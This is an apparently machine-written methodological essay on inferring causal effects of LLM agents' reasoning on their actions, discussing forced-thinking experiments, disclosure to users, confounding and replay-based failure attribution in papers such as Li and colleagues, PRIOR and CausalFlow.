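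Fong and Grimmer recommend measuring the other features and adjusting for them, which is possible because every potential confounder is in the text. They warn against adjusting for consequences of the feature under study, such as the negative tone of an attack. A model writes its thoughts from beginning to end, so a mention of the rule can influence only what comes after it. A researcher can therefore adjust for the sentences before the mention, but should not adjust for later ones.

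She can't adjust for the entire thought, though, because its full text determines the label. Thoughts with exactly the same words all get the same label, so she would have no thought without the label to compare with one that has it.

Feng and colleagues suspected that length and review were proxies for something else. They had a language model convert each trace into a graph of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The share of failed steps predicted correctness for every model on both mathematics and science questions, more consistently than length or review did. They think this share explains the other two associations. That is plausible, since failed attempts make a trace longer, but the share of failed steps is also a property of the trace and could itself be correlated with some other cause.

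Researchers can also find associations by chance if they develop their categories on the data they later analyse. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami et al., 2022) recommends developing the categories on one part of the texts and using the rest only once, to estimate the effect. Bouzenia and Pradel, by contrast, developed their labels while reading trajectories.

### Thoughts the model never writes

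If the shop's prompt requires the agent to mention the one-change rule, all of a thousand sampled thoughts may mention it, leaving the log with no thoughts that omit the rule for comparison. Statisticians call this a lack of support. If a thought *t*′ has zero probability in context *o*, P(*a* | *t*′, *o*) is undefined, even though the researcher could paste *t*′ in and observe what the agent does.

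A language model gives almost any text some probability, but a thought with a probability of one in a million may not appear in a million runs. Common sampling settings also exclude unlikely tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, it writes only one thought per context, so repeated sampling produces no other thought to compare it with.

Mouseli and Moayedi found an effect of this kind that ordinary logs would have missed. In their file task, neither model moved a locked file in any pair of histories when it used its own reasoning. With substituted reasoning that treated the file as unlocked, one model moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104. A log of the models' own runs would have contained few such thoughts, if any, so it couldn't have shown how strongly they would affect the models' actions.

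Support can also fail for the content that accompanies a label. A sentence like "I should explain this limit to her" makes sense only in a thought that has already mentioned the limit. Fong and Grimmer let the researcher either measure this extra content and adjust for it or count it as part of the feature. The second option estimates the combined effect of mentioning the limit and whatever plans usually follow, not the effect of the mention alone.

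An action that never varies is less of a problem, because we can still estimate the effect on it. Feng and colleagues left out questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, since they provide no signal for a correlation. But the estimated difference in accuracy between longer and shorter traces on these questions is zero, so leaving them out makes length look more important than it is across all questions.

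### Effects that run through later turns

An agent's thought can also have effects several turns later, because the agent's action changes what it reads next. Li and colleagues make this point about messages to users, which shape the user's reply and so the rest of the episode.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a thought about the one-change rule at the first turn helps the kettle agent get the final order right. Let the true effects be as follows:

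- With the thought, the agent tells the customer about the limit in 80% of episodes. Without it, the agent does so in 30%.
- If the customer knows about the limit, the final order is right in 90% of episodes. If she doesn't, it is right in 40%.
- The thought also stays in the agent's prompt and adds 5 points to either of those rates.

The final order is then right in 85% of episodes with the thought (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45%) and 55% without it (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%), so the effect is 30 points. To compare like with like, the researcher might now compare only episodes in which the customer knows about the limit, or only those in which the customer doesn't. The difference would be 5 points in both groups. Adjusting for the later context removes 25 of the 30 points because the thought improves the order mainly by making the customer more likely to know about the limit.

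Such an adjustment can also create a false association. Some customers know about the limit because they read the shop's rules themselves. Among the customers who know, those the agent didn't tell are mostly these careful readers. They may also make fewer mistakes later, which could make the thought appear harmful.

A better approach is to fix the context in which the thought began and let everything after it vary. The earlier proof still applies if *V* includes the customer's replies and tool results as well as the model's later draws. To study a thought at the second turn, the researcher fixes the context at that turn instead.

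Counting labels over a whole trajectory loses the order of its thoughts and actions. A coding agent usually writes more about debugging after its fix fails a test, so debugging thoughts can predict failure because the failing test prompted them.

### Category shares for whole models

Li and colleagues report what share of each model's thoughts falls into each category, but they don't link individual thoughts to the actions that followed. These shares are even weaker evidence about causes than an association between individual thoughts and actions would be. Suppose 60% of an agent's thoughts are mainly planning, and half of all its thoughts are followed by messages that disclose information. Those figures would be the same whether disclosure followed 83% of the planning thoughts and none of the others, or 17% of the planning thoughts and all of the others.

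Comparing the shares of different models doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues tested only seven models, which differ in much more than how often they plan. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 143,209 trajectories and found that agents with nearly equal success rates could have consistently different workflows, so a distinctive profile doesn't have to mean a different outcome.

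Differences between two profiles of the same model are also hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues changed GPT-5's thinking format, its share of tool-calling thoughts rose by 15.1 points. Its success rate barely changed on retail tasks (73.2% to 73.9%) but rose from 42% to 52% on airline tasks. This isn't evidence that tool-calling thoughts help, because the new format also changed the prompt and how the agent called its tools, and the airline gain amounts to five of 50 tasks.

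It isn't even clear what the effect of a share would be. Shares add up to 100%, so, as Egami and colleagues point out, there is no straightforward way to change one while holding the others constant. An agent that plans more and attends less to the user may act quite differently from one that plans more and attends less to the database, even if the share of planning rises equally in both.

### What repeated sampling can settle

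A researcher who can run the model, not just read a log, can return to one context, sample 200 thoughts, and then sample the action 50 times after each. If the agent sends a warning about half the time after every thought, the differences between those thoughts don't affect how often it warns. If it nearly always warns after some thoughts and almost never after others, the content of the thoughts affects whether it warns in this context. A log with one action per thought could show an overall warning rate of 50% in either case.

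She can also study single sentences this way. If she fixes the context and the thought so far, the model's next sentence is effectively random, so she can compare what the agent does after different next sentences while letting the rest of the thought vary. In the kettle example, the earlier sentence about the customer would be the same in every run, so the comparison would show whether mentioning the rule leads to the closing sentence about a warning or merely tends to appear with it. It would not separate the effect of mentioning the rule from the effect of anything else in the same sentence.

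*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of resampling to study models' decisions. The method takes many runs. The researchers sample 100 continuations per sentence, and a comparison between two sets of that size has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, although averaging over many sentences reduces it. The method also works only where the model's decision varies. For one experiment on job applications, they chose a model whose answers varied a lot and kept eight prompts on which it recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. This experiment's results describe close decisions, and the same sentences might have no effect when the model would always reject the applicant.

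Resampling can't show what would follow from a thought that the model never writes, or from a copy of the original thought with only one statement changed. To test these cases, a researcher has to insert, delete or move text herself. The result may be text that the model would not plausibly have written, which Macar and colleagues call an off-policy edit, and the model may react to the oddness of the text as well as to its meaning.

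Choosing among sampled thoughts does not change their content, so a better result does not show that the content caused it. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and selected the one with the smallest share of failed steps, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on a mathematics competition. Selecting by any good predictor of accuracy would raise it, whether or not the predictor is a cause, so this result is not the causal evidence they present it as. Similarly, someone who holds picnics only when the barometer is high will get better weather without having changed it. Their other experiment does test causation, because they edited the traces themselves. They deleted the failed attempts from incorrect traces and let the model continue, and its accuracy rose substantially.

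## What changes when an agent is made to think?

The bluntest way to intervene on an agent's reasoning is to control whether it reasons at all. Li and colleagues did this with seven models on three benchmarks in which a language model plays the user. Two of them, retail and airline, come from τ-bench, where the agent exchanges goods or changes flights for customers. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and it has told the user the required facts. In the third, the agent is a phone's built-in assistant and is scored on the milestones it reaches.

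The researchers made the agents think in two ways. In the function form, the agent has an extra tool called "think", and the prompt tells it to call this tool before every other action, as its "HIGHEST priority". Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduces the definition of a similar tool and remarks that it "does nothing at all". Such a tool only saves the thought in the context, where the model can read it at later turns and the user can't. In the prefix form, the model writes its thought directly before the action, and the researchers compared this agent with one that writes only actions. They used the prefix form on the retail and airline tasks but not on the phone tasks.

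### Scores with and without thinking

In the prefix form, the effect of thinking depended on the benchmark. These are the percentages of tasks each model completed:

| Model | Retail, without → with thinking | Airline, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2 → 73.9 | 50.0 → 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.0 → 67.8 | 46.9 → 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 → 66.4 | 44.9 → 40.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 64.4 → 64.4 | 60.0 → 60.0 |
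| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.2 → 69.3 | 52.0 → 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.5 → 10.4 | 14.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 → 22.6 | 34.0 → 40.0 |

Five of the seven models did better on the 50 airline tasks when they had to think. Each task is worth two points, and the five gains amount to one, two, two, three and eight tasks. Even the gain of eight, for gpt-oss-120b, is hard to judge from the totals, because they don't show how many tasks changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way. If eight improved and none got worse, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If twelve improved and four got worse, the figure would be about 8%. Qwen's loss on retail, from 62 completed tasks to 26, is far too large to be noise.

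In the function form, thinking mostly lowered scores, and Gemini-2.5-Pro lost the most. Li and colleagues give its retail scores as 67.83 and 37.43 and the drop as 37.00 points, but the two scores differ by 30.40, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The second score also looks odd because the retail benchmark has 115 tasks, and no whole number of them makes 37.43% (43 tasks would be 37.39%). The table also lists a 14-point drop in gpt-oss-120b's airline score, which fell 16 points, from 34 to 18. Neither error changes the direction of the result.

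For the later version of the study, *Thinking Is Not Telling*, the researchers tested the function form on five models with three runs per task, and turned the phone score into a pass or fail:

| Model | Retail, without → with | Airline, without → with | Phone, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
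| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Thinking lowered ten of the fifteen scores. The drop was clearest in retail, where four of the five models lost between 4 and 8 points. Consistency also fell, with DeepSeek-V3.1's chance of completing the same retail task in both of two attempts dropping from 59.7% to 46.1%. On the phone tasks the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

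In this table, gpt-oss-120b loses less than 5 points on the airline tasks, compared with 16 in the first version, and its score without thinking is 11 points higher than before. These differences probably show how much a single run on 50 tasks can vary. The five models don't include Gemini or Qwen, so the largest losses in the first version weren't retested. Li and colleagues originally concluded that forced thinking was consistently harmful. In the later version they write that forced thinking has "unstable utility", which fits both tables better.

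Anthropic reported in 2025 that a think tool helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same retail and airline benchmarks. The tool alone raised the model's retail score from 78.3% to 81.2%. On airline tasks, the tool combined with a prompt containing examples of how to reason about airline requests raised the score from 37% to 57%, while the tool alone helped less. Anthropic tested four configurations, but none used this prompt without the tool, so the examples may account for some of the 20-point gain.

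Claude could also skip the think tool when it didn't need it, whereas the agents in Li and colleagues' study had to think before every step. This may explain the different results, but the model and the prompts differed too. "Extended thinking", in which Claude reasons before it starts its response, did not improve its score on retail, which was 77.0% with extended thinking and 78.3% without any thinking. Anthropic later improved this feature and now recommends it over the think tool in most cases, so a result about one form of thinking can go out of date quickly.

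In other comparisons, the effect of thinking also depends on the task. In *D-CORE* (2026), Qwen3 models were better with reasoning than without it at making several tool calls at once and at recognising when no available tool fits the request. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude 4 Opus as agents that move through simulated environments. Thinking improved their scores on perception and planning but lowered their success at actions that need precision, such as aligning themselves with an object.

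### What the comparison identifies

Because the same model attempts the same tasks in both conditions, hard tasks can't produce the difference in the way they can when a researcher compares labelled thoughts. For a given model and benchmark, the experiment estimates

P(success | do(thinking required)) − P(success | do(thinking not required))

This effect is causal, but it is the total effect of requiring the agent to think. In the function form, the requirement adds an instruction to the prompt, a tool to the list, and an extra step before each action. The thoughts also stay in the context, which makes it longer at every turn. Any of these changes could affect what the agent does, even if the thoughts contained nothing useful.

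The action format alone can greatly change how many tasks an agent completes. Without thinking, gpt-oss-120b completed 16.5% of retail tasks when it had to write its actions as text, and 63.8% with ordinary tool calls in the later version of the study. This 47-point difference is many times larger than the effect of thinking on this model in either format.

A researcher could test whether the content of the thoughts affects the scores by requiring the agent to call the think tool at every step but replacing whatever it writes with the same neutral sentence. If Gemini still lost 30 points on retail, the content of its thoughts would not explain the loss. If the loss disappeared, something about the thoughts, perhaps only their length, would be the cause. Li and colleagues did not run this control for the scores.

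Another comparison is to let the agent think before each action, then either keep the thought in its context or delete it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning raised Qwen3 models' scores by about 2 to 5% on multi-turn tool-calling tasks. So a thought can also affect actions later than the one it was written for.

This also means that an agent that skips one thought is not like an agent that never thinks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, took successful runs by a small Qwen model in a simulated science laboratory and an online shop. They picked a turn, kept the reasoning up to that point, and deleted all the reasoning after it. Then they had the model generate each later action four times and counted how often it matched the original:

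recovery rate at turn *j* = matching actions at turn *j* / 4

Some reasoning supported only the next action, while other reasoning was enough for several turns. The test probably overstates how many turns the early reasoning supports, because Cheng and colleagues kept all the original actions and results in the context. The deleted thoughts therefore still had some influence through the actions they had helped to choose. The practical result doesn't depend on this, however. An agent trained to reason only when needed used 80% fewer reasoning tokens on the shopping tasks than an agent with standard training, and performed about as well.

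### Shorter messages

Li and colleagues explain the losses by what the agents told their users. When an agent had to think, they argue, it wrote shorter messages, told the user less and became "introverted". They measured length in two ways, leaving the thoughts out of both:

- tokens per response = tokens in all messages to users / number of messages
- long responses per trajectory = number of messages with at least 150 tokens / number of trajectories

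The analysis of the long responses used paired tests, which measure the difference within each matched pair of runs instead of comparing two overall averages. This is sensible because some tasks need much longer conversations than others, and pairing removes that variation.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose the kettle agent sends four 200-token messages when it doesn't think and two when it does. Tokens per response stay the same, but the number of long responses falls by half. If thinking cut each message from 600 tokens to 160, tokens per response would fall by almost three quarters, but the number of long responses wouldn't change. A customer can also miss the one-change rule in a message of any length.

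For the later version, the researchers also varied how much the agents thought. They compared no thinking, the normal think tool, and instructions to think less or more than usual. More thinking didn't reliably improve performance or lengthen messages, and in several settings messages became shorter. If thinking itself made agents terse, one would expect messages to shorten steadily as the effort increased, but they didn't.

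To study what the messages contained, Li and colleagues split them into single statements and sorted these with an action taxonomy. A statement is *information disclosure* if it reports something the agent has found or lists a choice, and a *user engagement request* if it asks the user to do something, such as answer a question. GPT-4.1 applied the labels, and a person checked 20 trajectories of DeepSeek-V3.1, half of them with thinking. The check gives these average numbers of statements per trajectory:

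| Labeller | Disclosure, without → with | Requests, without → with | Both, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.8 → 32.5 | 11.2 → 9.0 | 59.0 → 41.5 |
| Human | 47.1 → 37.8 | 11.0 → 10.1 | 58.1 → 47.9 |

Both labellers found less disclosure when the agent had to think. They disagreed on the size of the drop, partly because they counted different numbers of statements. In the runs with thinking, the human counted 47.9 statements per trajectory and GPT-4.1 counted 41.5.

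Disclosures fell more than requests did, by 20% against 8% in the human's count and by 32% against 20% in GPT-4.1's. But most statements were disclosures in both conditions, so their share of all statements changed little, from 81% without thinking to 79% with it in the human's count and from 81% to 78% in GPT-4.1's. Each condition also had only ten trajectories, so one list of 20 products in a single trajectory would raise that condition's average by two statements.

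Such lists are a more general problem for this measure, because every item counts as a disclosure. If the kettle agent lists nine red kettles and warns the customer about the one-change rule, the list counts as nine disclosures and the warning as one. Dropping the list would then look nine times as serious as dropping the warning, even though losing the list would do the customer no harm and losing the warning could ruin her order.

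The taxonomy in the later version deals with this better. GPT-4.1 marks whether a message contains each of five kinds of information, however much of it there is:

- *State correction* corrects something the user wrongly believes, for example that an order is still pending.
- *Option* presents the choices available.
- *Constraint* states a rule or limit, such as the kettle shop's one-change rule.
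- *Consequence* describes what will follow from the user's decision, such as a refund.
- *Proactive retrieval* gives the user something the agent looked up without being asked.

Failed episodes most often lacked state corrections and constraints. This finding is more useful than a total count because it points to the information that users might need before they decide. The association may not be causal, though, because tasks with many rules are harder and also give the agent more rules to leave out.

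### Does less disclosure explain the losses?

The proposed explanation is that thinking makes the agent disclose less, and that the missing information makes the task more likely to fail. Disclosure would then be a mediator, and its share of the total effect could be anywhere from zero to more than 100%.

Suppose the kettle agent tells customers about the one-change rule in 80% of episodes without thinking and in 50% with it. As before, the order comes out right in 90% of episodes if the customer knows the rule and in 40% if she doesn't. Suppose also that thinking helps the agent use its tools correctly, which adds 5 points to the success rate whether or not the customer knows the rule. The success rate is then 80% without thinking and 70% with it. Telling fewer customers about the rule lowers the rate by 15 points, and better tool use raises it by 5.

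Gemini-2.5-Pro seems at first to be a counterexample. It had the largest fall in score in the function form, but no significant change in long responses. If its score fell because it disclosed less, and if message length indicates disclosure, its messages should have become much shorter.

But the table of long responses isn't labelled with the form of thinking it covers. It includes Qwen, which has scores only in the prefix form, so it may well cover that form. Thinking didn't change Gemini's scores at all in that form, so unchanged message lengths would be no surprise. Gemini would then no longer be a counterexample, but the table also wouldn't bear directly on the function form, where thinking did the most consistent harm. Most models also did better on airline tasks in the prefix form, so any that wrote fewer long messages there and still improved would count against the explanation.

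Thinking can also hurt performance when an agent has no user to inform. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three Qwen models on choosing tools for a request, with a score that rewards right choices and penalises wrong ones. With thinking switched on, Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 0.461 to 0.268, and the other two models' scores fell by 0.035 and 0.051. The embodied agents that lost precision didn't have to keep anyone informed either. Disclosure can't explain these losses, so some of the harm in the retail tasks may also have another cause.

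The best evidence for the second link comes from an intervention in the later version. Li and colleagues took failed episodes and found the last point at which the user had to make a decision before the agent first changed the database. They inserted the information relevant to that decision there and checked whether the agent's first change was correct. Inserting this information corrected the change significantly more often than inserting extra words or content from the agent's thinking did.

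What the agent tells the user can affect its own next action. This result applies to failed episodes, where missing information is most likely to have been the problem, and to information the researchers had already identified as relevant. The researchers did not test whether thinking caused the agent to withhold that information, and it might have done so without thinking.

The first version ends with a prompt that tells the agent to "disclose as much information as possible". With it, the three models tested completed two to four more retail tasks and zero to two more airline tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt can "recover" performance, but they had tried it only on agents that weren't thinking and so hadn't lost any performance to thinking. The gains suggest that more disclosure helps agents in general, but they don't show that restoring disclosure would remove the loss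 from thinking.

For the later version, they gave the prompt to both thinking and non-thinking agents, and report that it reduces the harm from forced thinking. This is much closer to the test the explanation needs. The result depends on how much more the prompt helps thinking agents than non-thinking ones, because a gain of 5 points in both groups would leave the loss from forced thinking unchanged. The prompt could also help for reasons unrelated to disclosure, such as drawing the agent's attention back to the customer after an instruction that made thinking its highest priority.

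A cleaner experiment would take the choice away from the agent. Before each of the customer's decisions, separate software would add the relevant rule to the agent's message, with the same wording in every run. In the kettle example, every customer would then know about the limit, and the success rates would be:

| | The agent chooses what to disclose | Software adds the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 80% | 90% |
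| With thinking | 70% | 95% |

The loss of 10 points becomes a gain of 5, which shows that thinking caused the loss through its effect on disclosure. If thinking caused failures by making the agent confuse its tools, the loss would remain, and the right-hand column might read 90% and 80%. The researcher would have to know which rule matters in each task, but benchmarks come with a correct solution, so she could prepare the notices in advance.

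### A tempting story about planning

GPT-5's share of tool-calling thoughts and its airline score both rose when it changed from the function form to the prefix form. These two increases don't establish that planning its tool calls made the agent more successful, though a reader could easily infer it.

But Li and colleagues suggest that planning may be "suboptimal" with users, because the agent often doesn't yet know enough to act and ought to ask. If so, a shift towards planning tool calls should have lowered the score. The retail score hardly moved, which would support a third explanation, that such planning makes no difference. Someone who had only the category shares could easily give any of these three explanations.

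The comparison also leaves out that GPT-5 completed about half of the airline tasks without thinking in either format. The 10-point gap between the two formats is therefore mostly a drop in the function format (from 50.7% to 42.0% in the later version), while thinking in the prefix format gained only one task. The rise in tool-calling thoughts doesn't explain why thinking in the function format made GPT-5 do worse.

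A richer action taxonomy would help describe what changes when an agent has to think. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Act·onomy, built from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. It has ten main categories, such as planning, reflecting, executing and *grounding*, which covers exchanges with users, tools and surroundings. These are divided into 46 subcategories and 120 more specific ones. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences and agreed with a kappa of 0.87 on the main categories and 0.72 on the subcategories. The sentences came from research papers, though, and agreement could be lower on an agent's own messy output.

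Act·onomy applies the same categories to thoughts and actions, which can distort comparisons like the one by Li and colleagues. Suppose an agent's actions receive 40 labels, 10 of them for grounding. If the agent then has to think, and its thoughts receive another 40 labels for planning and reasoning, grounding falls from 25% to 12.5% of the total. The agent would look more introverted even if it sent the same messages. A fair comparison would count only the labels on its actions.

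Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to look for signs of failure in a coding agent. In one failed run, the agent noted that it should test its fix, recognised that it couldn't, and submitted the fix anyway. They then looked for the same pattern of recognising a limit and then submitting in 32 runs. It appeared in 4 of the 16 failures and 1 of the 16 successes, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

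The difference in reflection was clearer. In the last three turns, reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. But the agent may have reflected more because the run was already going badly, just as a failing test prompts thoughts about debugging. The labels are useful for finding patterns worth testing, but comparing successes with failures can't show whether those patterns cause the outcome.

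### Reasoning before tool calls

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a pattern and then tested it. They trained a model that can process images to use two tools, one for zooming in and one for running code. For the first stage of training, they made three sets of 2,000 demonstrations and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The tool-using demonstrations contained one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The second stage was the same for every model and used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

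The models reached similar accuracy but used tools at very different rates. The one trained on single calls used tools on 75% of the test questions, the middle one on 21%, and the one trained on the most calls on 5%. The demonstrations also differed in how much reasoning came before each call, averaging 623, 302 and 161 tokens respectively. So models trained with less reasoning before each call used tools less often.

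The number of calls per demonstration confounds this association. The demonstrations had about the same total length, so those with more calls had less room for reasoning before each one. The number of calls alone might explain the change in habits.

To separate the two, Hu and colleagues worked within the third set. They selected the demonstrations with the longest average reasoning before a call, enough to make up a quarter of the training text, and repeated them so that the total amount of training stayed the same. They compared the result with random selections of the same size:

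| Training demonstrations | Accuracy after both stages |
|---|---|
| The full set | 66.24% |
| Longest reasoning before each call | 69.75% |
| Random selection | 66.67% |
| Random selection, matched for source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.39% |
| Longest total reasoning | 65.15% |

Selecting demonstrations with longer reasoning before each call gained 3.5 points over the full set. The matched random selection, which ignored reasoning length, gained 2.2 points, so the mix of demonstrations explains most of the improvement. The other 1.4 points are consistent with the idea that reasoning before a call helps. But demonstrations with longer reasoning may also be better in ways that the matching missed, for example because a more capable system wrote them.

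Hu and colleagues then took another selection of demonstrations from the same set and cut about half of the reasoning before each call, always from the middle. They left the questions, calls, results and answers unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.92% to 65.85%. This is stronger evidence because both conditions use the same demonstrations, which differ only in the cut.

This comparison doesn't show whether the amount of reasoning made the difference. Removing the middle of the reasoning can leave an instruction to zoom in on a chart without the reason for doing so, so the reasoning becomes less coherent as well as shorter. The researchers also trained on the shortened demonstrations for four rounds instead of two, to keep the total amount of reasoning about equal. As a result, the model trained on them saw every call and answer twice as often. Testing a version rewritten to half the length,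 but still coherent, would separate the effect of length from that of coherence.

Longer reasoning seems to have improved how the model used its tools. Without tools, the model trained on the examples with the longest reasoning before each call scored about the same as the model trained on the full set (68.6% and 68.9%). Access to tools raised the long-reasoning model's score by 1.2 points and lowered the full-set model's by 2.7. On one set of mathematics questions, a language-model judge found that the long-reasoning model used the results of its code correctly in 71% of cases, compared with 42% for the full-set model. Each model chose when to run code, though, so the two percentages come from different questions.

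All of these results concern what a model learns from reasoning in its training data. They don't show that the model's own reasoning guides its calls after training. The demonstrations may have taught it to choose better calls directly, in which case it would make the same calls after a much shorter thought. Testing this would require shortening or replacing what the trained model writes before a call and checking whether the call changes.

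## What can reading a single trajectory show?

Switching thinking on and off measures its average effect on a benchmark, but doesn't show how thinking led to failure in any one conversation. To study this, Li and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories from the same task, one with thinking and one without. They worked backwards from each outcome to the message they thought had led to it.

### The garden hose

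In the retail case, the simulated customer wants to return five items and cancel a garden hose she has just ordered. The order includes other items, and the shop can cancel only whole orders. The customer has instructions, which the agent can't see, to drop the cancellation if she can't cancel the hose alone. The agent should therefore process the returns and leave the hose order as it is.

The agent that had to think wrote that the customer wanted to return items from delivered orders and cancel "a pending garden hose order". It planned to confirm the details with her, including where to send the refund and why she was cancelling. Its message asked her to confirm the returns and the cancellation, but didn't mention that she would also lose the other items in the cancelled order. She agreed, and the task failed.

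The agent that ran without thinking told the customer that it could only cancel the entire order, and asked whether she would rather keep the other items. She kept them and went ahead with the returns, and the task succeeded.

Li and colleagues conclude that the thought left out the rule, that its narrow plan kept the warning out of the message, and that the message then misled the customer. The last claim is the most convincing, because the customer had instructions for exactly this situation and followed them once she knew the rule.

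The link from the thought to the message is weaker. The agent without thinking gave the warning, so the model can mention the rule without first writing a thought about it. The lack of a sentence about the rule in the thought therefore can't fully explain why the warning is missing from the message. A better candidate is something the thought does contain, such as the plan to confirm a few details, which the agent then carried out in its message. The phrase "garden hose order" also suggests that the agent may have taken the hose to be the whole order. In that case it had nothing to warn her about, and the misreading could have caused both the thought and the message.

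The other two cases are similar. An airline customer wanted a nonstop outbound flight and had forgotten that his return flight was already nonstop. The thinking agent offered him nonstop flights in both directions without pointing this out, and he changed the return flight unnecessarily. In the phone case, the user asked when Christmas was but wanted to know how many days away it was. The thinking agent gave the date, and the user thanked it. The other agent offered to turn on the Wi-Fi and check, which prompted the user to ask for the number of days.

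The airline case doesn't fit the description of thinking agents as "introverted" very well. The failing message listed six flights, including the one the customer already had, so it would score as quite informative if we counted disclosures. The agent had also misread the request, writing in its thought that the customer wanted nonstop flights for the whole round trip.

### How the researchers chose the cases

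Li and colleagues hand-picked cases in which the thinking agent failed and the agent without thinking succeeded. This is a sensible way to look for possible problems, but such pairs would exist even if thinking had no effect.

We can estimate how many from the later version of the study. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 71.0% of retail tasks on average, and its chance of completing the same task in both of two attempts was 59.7%. The difference, 11.3%, is the chance that it succeeds on the first attempt and fails on the second, or about 13 of the 115 tasks, although the agent didn't think in either attempt. If someone mislabelled the second attempts as "thinking", a researcher would have about 13 pairs to read, and in many of them she could probably find a message that left something out.

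The selection also excludes all of the thinking agent's successes, including those where the other agent failed, perhaps because it missed a rule that the thinking agent noticed. If the thinking agent left out a relevant rule in half of its successful runs and half of its failed ones, the omissions would not explain the failures, but someone who read only the failed runs would see an omission in half of them.

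To find out how common the mechanism is, a researcher would have to draw runs at random from both conditions, including successes, and have someone who doesn't know the outcome mark the omissions. Even then, the results would show only that omissions are associated with failures.

### What two runs leave open

A single pair of runs, one with thinking and one without, is weak evidence that thinking changes an agent's actions, even if the pair is random. Suppose an agent warns customers in 80% of runs without thinking and 50% of runs with it. There is a 40% chance that only the run without thinking contains a warning. If thinking made no difference and the agent warned customers in 65% of runs either way, that chance would still be 23%.

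The customer is also a language model, so her messages vary between runs too. In the retail case, she opened the failed run by asking to "return and cancel some items" and the successful one by asking for help with returns and "cancelling an item". The second wording makes it clearer that she wants to cancel one thing, which may have brought the rule to the agent's attention. The conversations may also have been at different stages, since the agent that ran without thinking already had a reason for the cancellation when it gave its warning, while the other agent was still asking for one. This objection is weaker for the phone case, where the benchmark fixes the user's opening message.

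Reading a single trajectory can still reveal failures that benchmark scores don't, such as an agent asking a customer to approve a step without telling her what else the step would do. The log also rules out some explanations of the failure, for example that the customer ignored a warning. A single case can also refute a general claim. The successful run refutes the claim that this agent must reason about a rule before it can mention it.

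The case also shows that the thought to test by intervening is the one just before the agent asked the customer to confirm, because improving a thought after the agent has cancelled the order can't prevent the cancellation.

### A test for the retail case

To test whether the thought affects the message, a researcher would restore the context at that point in the failed run, so that the customer's words and the order records are the same every time. She would then replace the thought with different texts and sample the agent's message 100 times after each. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this kind of replay to diagnose failures in how agents manage their context. It avoids rerunning the full task because later events can then diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

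These invented results show how to tell two explanations apart:

| Text before the message | Warnings if the thought suppressed them | Warnings if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original thought | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Original thought plus the cancellation rule | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Original thought plus an unrelated sentence | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Neutral placeholder | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

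Adding the rule to the thought produces the warning in both columns. This would show that the thought's content can affect the message. Adding an unrelated sentence instead tests whether the extra text alone could have produced the warning. But only replacing the thought with the placeholder shows whether the original thought did harm. In the right-hand column, the agent rarely gives the warning in this context with or without the thought, so adding the rule fixes a problem that the thought didn't cause.

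To connect the warning to the outcome, the researcher would also have to continue the conversations, sampling the customer's replies several times, and measure how often the task then succeeds.

### Replaying from a suspected step

Automated methods can apply this kind of test to many failed trajectories. They are needed because a reader with only the log often picks the wrong step. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, the best models given just the log identified the step responsible for a failure in only 14.2% of cases.

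That figure appears in the work of Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, who developed a procedure that tests each step of a failed trajectory except the last:

1. A language model reads the step, the steps before it and a description of the failure, and writes three slightly corrected versions. The step can be a piece of reasoning or a tool call.
2. The system puts each corrected version in place of the original and works out the later steps again.
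3. It checks whether the task now succeeds.

The step's *causal responsibility score* is

CRS(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if at least one corrected version of *s*ᵢ leads to success, and 0 otherwise

If several corrections succeed, the system keeps the one that changes the least text. Bonagiri and colleagues report these results:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
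| Programming (MBPP) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Difficult web questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical web research (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |
| All | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) |

At least one of the programming figures is wrong, because the paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures on 947 problems.

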